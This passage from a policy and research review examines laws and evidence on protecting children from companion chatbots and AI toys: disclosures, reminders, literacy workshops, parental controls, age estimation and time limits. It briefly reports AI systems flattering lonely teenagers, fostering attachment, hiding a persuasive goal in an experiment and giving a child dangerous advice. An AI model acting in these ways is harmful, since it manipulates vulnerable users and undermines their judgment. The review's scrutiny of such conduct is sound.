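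The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from users' attention. The inquiry gathers information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It could produce the evidence that the state laws lack, because the companies hold records of millions of real conversations.

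States can also use existing consumer laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Such a case does not depend on the definition of a companion chatbot, but the states will have to prove what the chatbot did, which New York's new laws mostly do not require.

### The European Union, Australia and China

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits any AI system that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances, if it materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion is unintended. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

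The European Commission's guidelines on this ban give the example of a toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, in return for digital rewards and praise. This encouragement is more deliberate than Miko 3's answer to a question about where to jump from, but the danger is much the same. A toy that persuades a child to play one more game would probably not break the ban, because the harm is too slight.

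The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation covers toys in general for children under 14. It treats risks to children's mental health as safety risks, like choking or toxic chemicals, so makers of AI toys will have to consider mental health risks before selling their toys. But the regulation does not apply until August 2030, when California's temporary ban will be almost over.

Australia has concentrated on harmful content. Industry codes registered by its online safety regulator, eSafety, took effect for AI companion chatbots in March 2026. They require companies to keep sexual, violent and self-harm material from children, using age checks where the risk is high, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes do little about chatbots that flatter lonely teenagers without showing them such material.

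China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. Companies would need a guardian's explicit consent before providing emotional companionship to a minor, and guardians could see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and set time limits. Services would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, compared with three hours in California's SB 243. The draft would also forbid emotional companions from obstructing users who want to leave, which is similar to California's rule against discouraging breaks.

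## Tests of particular safeguards

New laws in California and New York require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine, and forbid some kinds of friend-like talk to minors. Researchers have tested few of these measures on children. Most of these tests asked children how they felt about a machine, and did not check whether the children would repeat its wrong answer or take its advice.

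### Telling children what a robot lacks

The most detailed evidence from minors comes from the Netherlands. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), 144 children aged eight and nine each spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot. The robot mimed sports for them to guess, told a story and danced, using the same lines with every child. An experimenter sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, she explained what the robot lacked, for example that its story was already in its computer because robots can only say what someone has put there. With the others, she made remarks of the same length about something else, such as the creatures in fairy tales.

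| Average rating (1–5) | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Robot has human-like mental capacities | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Closeness | 3.75 | 3.89 |

The explanations had a large effect on how human the robot seemed and a smaller effect on trust. The difference in closeness was not statistically significant, but the children's answers varied enough that the true drop could be as large as 0.4 points, nearly the size of the measured drop in trust. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that disclosure does not affect attachment.

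Later experiments had mixed results. In *Transparent robots* (2023), which tested 276 children aged eight to ten, the robot told some of them that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. Those children felt less close to it and trusted it less. But when van Straten, Peter and Kühne tested 168 children aged seven to ten, neither hearing the robot describe itself nor seeing a person control it changed how close the children felt to it or how much they trusted it. All three experiments used a single session, so they can't show whether the effect of an explanation lasts.

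A disclosure's effect may depend on what it says. Van Straten and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which information about a robot's machine nature or programming barely changed how children saw the robot. They suggest that children can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind. If so, telling children "I can't feel sad when you leave" may change their view of a robot more than telling them "I am an AI".

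In the 2020 experiment, trust meant believing the robot was honest and well-meaning. The experiment did not test whether the explanations made children better at rejecting the robot's mistakes. A child who trusts a robot less might also ignore it when it is right.

### Labels and repeated reminders

The laws require repeated reminders, but no published experiment appears to have tested them on minors. In the best test of a similar notice, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that was trying to change their mind. One group saw no notice. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

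| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made practically no difference, although 98% of those who saw it remembered it. At least 98% of every group knew that they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no information. Revealing the chatbot's instructions halved its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that this effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

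A toy could similarly tell a child that its maker wants her to keep playing. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a four-year-old might not see why it matters. Such a disclosure would also do little about flattery that a model learned in training, because there might be no instruction from the maker to reveal.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders could do harm. They say that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, and often confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge them or gossip. Since confiding makes people feel closer, a reminder could strengthen the attachment. It could also make an isolated user feel more alone. They fear that, in the most extreme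 case, someone might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, and they point to a final message from a young person who died.

Their first point is well supported for adults. The backfire is a hypothesis, and one message cannot show that reminders cause suicidal thoughts. There is also some evidence against it. In Kleinert's experiment, an AI lost its advantage in creating closeness when people knew it was an AI. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that a chatbot's statements about being an AI made Americans like it less and have less confidence in it, but it did not report that these statements reduced emotional trust.

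Reminders may help most when users are unsure what they are talking to, as young children might be. A lonely sixteen-year-old who has used a companion for months already knows that it is an AI. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want to abolish reminders, but they are urging researchers to find the best wording and to study how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). A trial could randomly vary the reminders teenagers see over several weeks and measure their attachment and distress.

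### Changing how a machine talks

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 11- to 15-year-olds read conversations between a student and two versions of a chatbot, and felt less close to the version with plainer, machine-like wording. Both versions encouraged the student to talk to her classmates, so the experiment did not test whether plain wording would protect a teenager from bad advice. The machine-like version was not entirely plain either, because it said that "it knows being ignored can be upsetting" straight after denying that AI has feelings.

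Research on adults suggests that making a chatbot seem less human will not necessarily make people doubt its answers. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries, the most human-like version of a chatbot seemed more human than the least human-like one, but no more intelligent or competent. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found mixed results from experiments on human-like features. In one experiment, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not affect how much people trusted it.

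A small reduction in warmth could even be counterproductive. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that relationship-seeking AI made adults more attached to it, and that the effect peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking. Toning down an overbearing companion might therefore make it more appealing. Likewise, the Americans in *CompanionSim* trusted a chatbot less when it made claims about a personal relationship.

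Expressing uncertainty is more promising. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which learners adopted a chatbot's incorrect answers less often when it expressed uncertainty. This safeguard depends on the chatbot expressing uncertainty when its answers are likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer, a student can't tell which ones to check, and if it states a wrong answer confidently, she gets no warning. Children may not ask for this feature, since the younger students in Ozturk's workshops mostly built confident chatbots.

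Admitting mistakes is honest, but an apology can lead children to trust a machine more than they should, as seemed to happen with older children in Flanagan's naming game. A toy that apologizes should also tell the child how to check its next answer.

A second source that disagrees might also help, judging by Asch's experiments, in which one dissenter greatly reduced conformity. No study appears to have tested children with a dissenter added to a group of robots or chatbots. The nearest evidence comes from the Chinese children aged five to eight who sided with their teacher against a voice assistant, whether or not the teacher was right.

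A second chatbot would be easier to provide than a teacher. Ozturk and colleagues built a platform that let students send a reply to another model for checking or compare two models' answers side by side. They did not test whether either feature led students to reject more errors. A second model may also make the same mistake as the first.

### Lessons about AI

A good lesson should make students reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, which researchers call calibration. A lesson that only makes students suspicious would make the chatbot less influential but also less useful.

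Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian school-leavers aged 18 and 19. Nineteen, chosen at random, spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The rest read only a brief introduction. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

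| | Read the full text | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected right answers | 37% | 19% |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. Across right and wrong answers combined, students who had read the full text made the correct choice about 57% of the time, compared with about 63% for the others. The text seems to have made students more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. There were too few students to rule out a useful drop in the acceptance of wrong answers.

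A longer, more practical lesson worked better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them learned how chatbots produce errors, then practised judging replies and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

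| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. They did not reliably reject more good prompts than the others, so distrust alone does not explain their gains. This is the best sign here that a lesson can improve calibration in minors, but the evidence is limited because the school assigned whole classes by timetable, and the workshop group may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

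Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out some skills, including spotting flattery, checking facts elsewhere and deciding when not to use AI. A pupil who can tell that a science answer is incomplete may still believe a companion that says her friends are jealous of her.

Other lessons have changed children's attitudes in opposite directions. *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop in which 26 middle-school girls trusted ChatGPT too much at first and became disillusioned after seeing its mistakes. But in *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (2021), middle- and high-school students who spent a week programming a voice assistant came to see Alexa as more intelligent and feel closer to it. Participants in the *Learning Affects Trust* (2022) workshops also began to see such assistants as more like friends, and only about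 a quarter said their trust had changed.

The difference probably arises because children find reasons to doubt a machine when they look for its mistakes, but reasons to admire it when they build something that works. Lessons in programming a chatbot may be excellent for other purposes, but schools should not assume that they protect children from its influence.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, concludes that AI literacy adjusts people's trust to suit the system rather than just raising it. It also reports that people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, while very experienced users may rely on AI too much. Schools therefore need to measure what pupils do, since pupils' own ratings of their familiarity with AI and their thinking skills did not predict how well they handled the chatbot in the French experiment.

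### Parents, controls and alerts

No experiment appears to have tested whether playing with an AI toy alongside a parent reduces its influence. Van Straten and colleagues cite two somewhat encouraging studies of television. In one, children changed their view of gender stereotypes on television after an experimenter contradicted them. In the other, drawing children's attention to a victim's feelings changed how they saw violence. In Van Straten and colleagues' own experiment, an adult sat next to the child and kept explaining the robot, as a well-prepared parent might, but the adult interrupted 14 times in 12 minutes, which few parents will do.

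Parental controls depend on parents turning them on, and most parents have not done so on social media. In January 2024, the head of Snapchat's parent company told the US Senate that the app had about 20 million teenage users in the United States, and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than one in ten teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. Comparable figures for chatbots do not seem to be public. Parents may take chatbots more seriously, but a law that leaves settings to parents should still make the safe setting the default.

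OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours and switch off memory, and OpenAI may alert the parent if its systems detect that the teenager is in serious distress. A Washington Post columnist got around the controls in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account.

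Product tests have found a missed alert on the Bondu toy and missing records in Miko's app. No study appears to have measured how many real crises alerts to parents catch, how many false alarms they raise, or whether teenagers stop confiding in a chatbot that might tell their parents. Teenagers who stop might confide in a friend instead, which would be a good result, or in a chatbot with no alerts.

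### Age checks and bans for minors

Software that estimates age from a face is least useful for people close to 18, the age that matters most legally. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs. On a common set of visa photographs, the average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years a decade earlier. Errors were generally larger for women's faces.

An average error of three years matters a great deal near a cut-off. If the errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low, someone who has just turned 17 has about a 40% chance of passing as 18. A company could cut that chance to about 2% by requiring users to look at least 25, but roughly nine in ten 20-year-olds would then have to prove their age another way. Some programs do better with teenagers, while poor lighting and cheap cameras make age harder to estimate.

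OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates age without a photograph, using signals such as the times of day when someone is active, how long the account has existed and the age the user has given. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get extra protections, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. No independent test of its accuracy appears to be public, and an overall figure would be a poor guide to its accuracy for 17-year-olds, who probably use ChatGPT much as 18-year-olds do.

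Character.AI went further in late 2025, first limiting under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then removing their access to it and offering them other features, such as making interactive stories. The company had said that fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18, but that figure would exclude children who claimed to be adults.

The ban surely reduced some teenagers' use of Character.AI, but it may not have reduced their use of companions overall, because they could have moved to a rival or claimed to be adults. Nobody appears to have published a study that followed them. Such a study could have tested whether losing a companion leads teenagers back to their friends, and whether the most attached become distressed.

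### Time limits and tests before sale

No trial appears to have tested whether limiting session length makes children less attached to a chatbot or less likely to take its advice. Evidence from other products suggests that weak limits do little to reduce use. TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who could enter a passcode to continue. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024, the feature reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

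Stricter limits can also fail. China restricted minors' video gaming in 2019, but a 2023 study by David Zendle and colleagues found no evidence that heavy gaming had declined in the part of the industry they studied. Their data did not identify which players were minors, so they could have missed a drop among children. By ending the conversation, a chatbot company could enforce a limit more effectively than TikTok did, but only on accounts it knows belong to children.

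Nobody has properly evaluated testing toys before sale either. The most encouraging case is Kumma, the teddy bear that improved between PIRG's two rounds of tests. But its maker knew what PIRG had asked in the first round, so the improvement may not extend to subjects PIRG did not test. A better evaluation would use new questions each time, repeat them because the toys' answers vary, and include children as well as adults pretending to be children. It would then compare how toys that passed and toys that failed behave in ordinary homes.

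| Safeguard | Influence targeted | Ages tested | Strength of evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining that a robot lacks feelings and understanding | Trust and closeness | 7–10 | Moderate for trust, mixed for closeness | No test of behaviour |
| AI label or repeated reminder | Persuasion, attachment | Adults | Good evidence that a label alone does little; reminders untested | Users already know |
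| Revealing the machine's instructions | Persuasion | Adults | Good, from one experiment | May fade; untested on minors |
| Less human-like wording or voice | Attachment, advice | 11–15, adults | Moderate for closeness, weak for belief | May not reduce belief in answers |
| Expressing uncertainty | Belief in wrong answers | Learners | Promising but limited | Fails when the machine is confidently wrong |
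| Admitting mistakes | Belief in wrong answers | 4–7, adults | Weak | Can restore unearned trust |
| A second source that disagrees | Conformity, belief | 5–8, adults | Inference only | The second source may be wrong |
| AI-literacy lessons | Belief in wrong answers | 13–15, 18–19 | Moderate for a practical workshop, weak for a short text | May only increase suspicion |
| Playing alongside a parent | All kinds | None with AI toys | Indirect | Needs constant attention |
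| Parental controls and alerts | Advice, attachment | Product tests | Weak | Low take-up, missed conversations |
| Age checks and bans for minors | All kinds | Teenagers and adults, for accuracy | Good evidence of errors near 18; effect on influence unknown | Misjudged ages, switching to rivals |
| Time limits | Attachment | Teenagers on social media | Weak | Easy to extend or avoid |
| Testing before sale | Harmful advice and content | Adult testers | Weak | Misses untested subjects |
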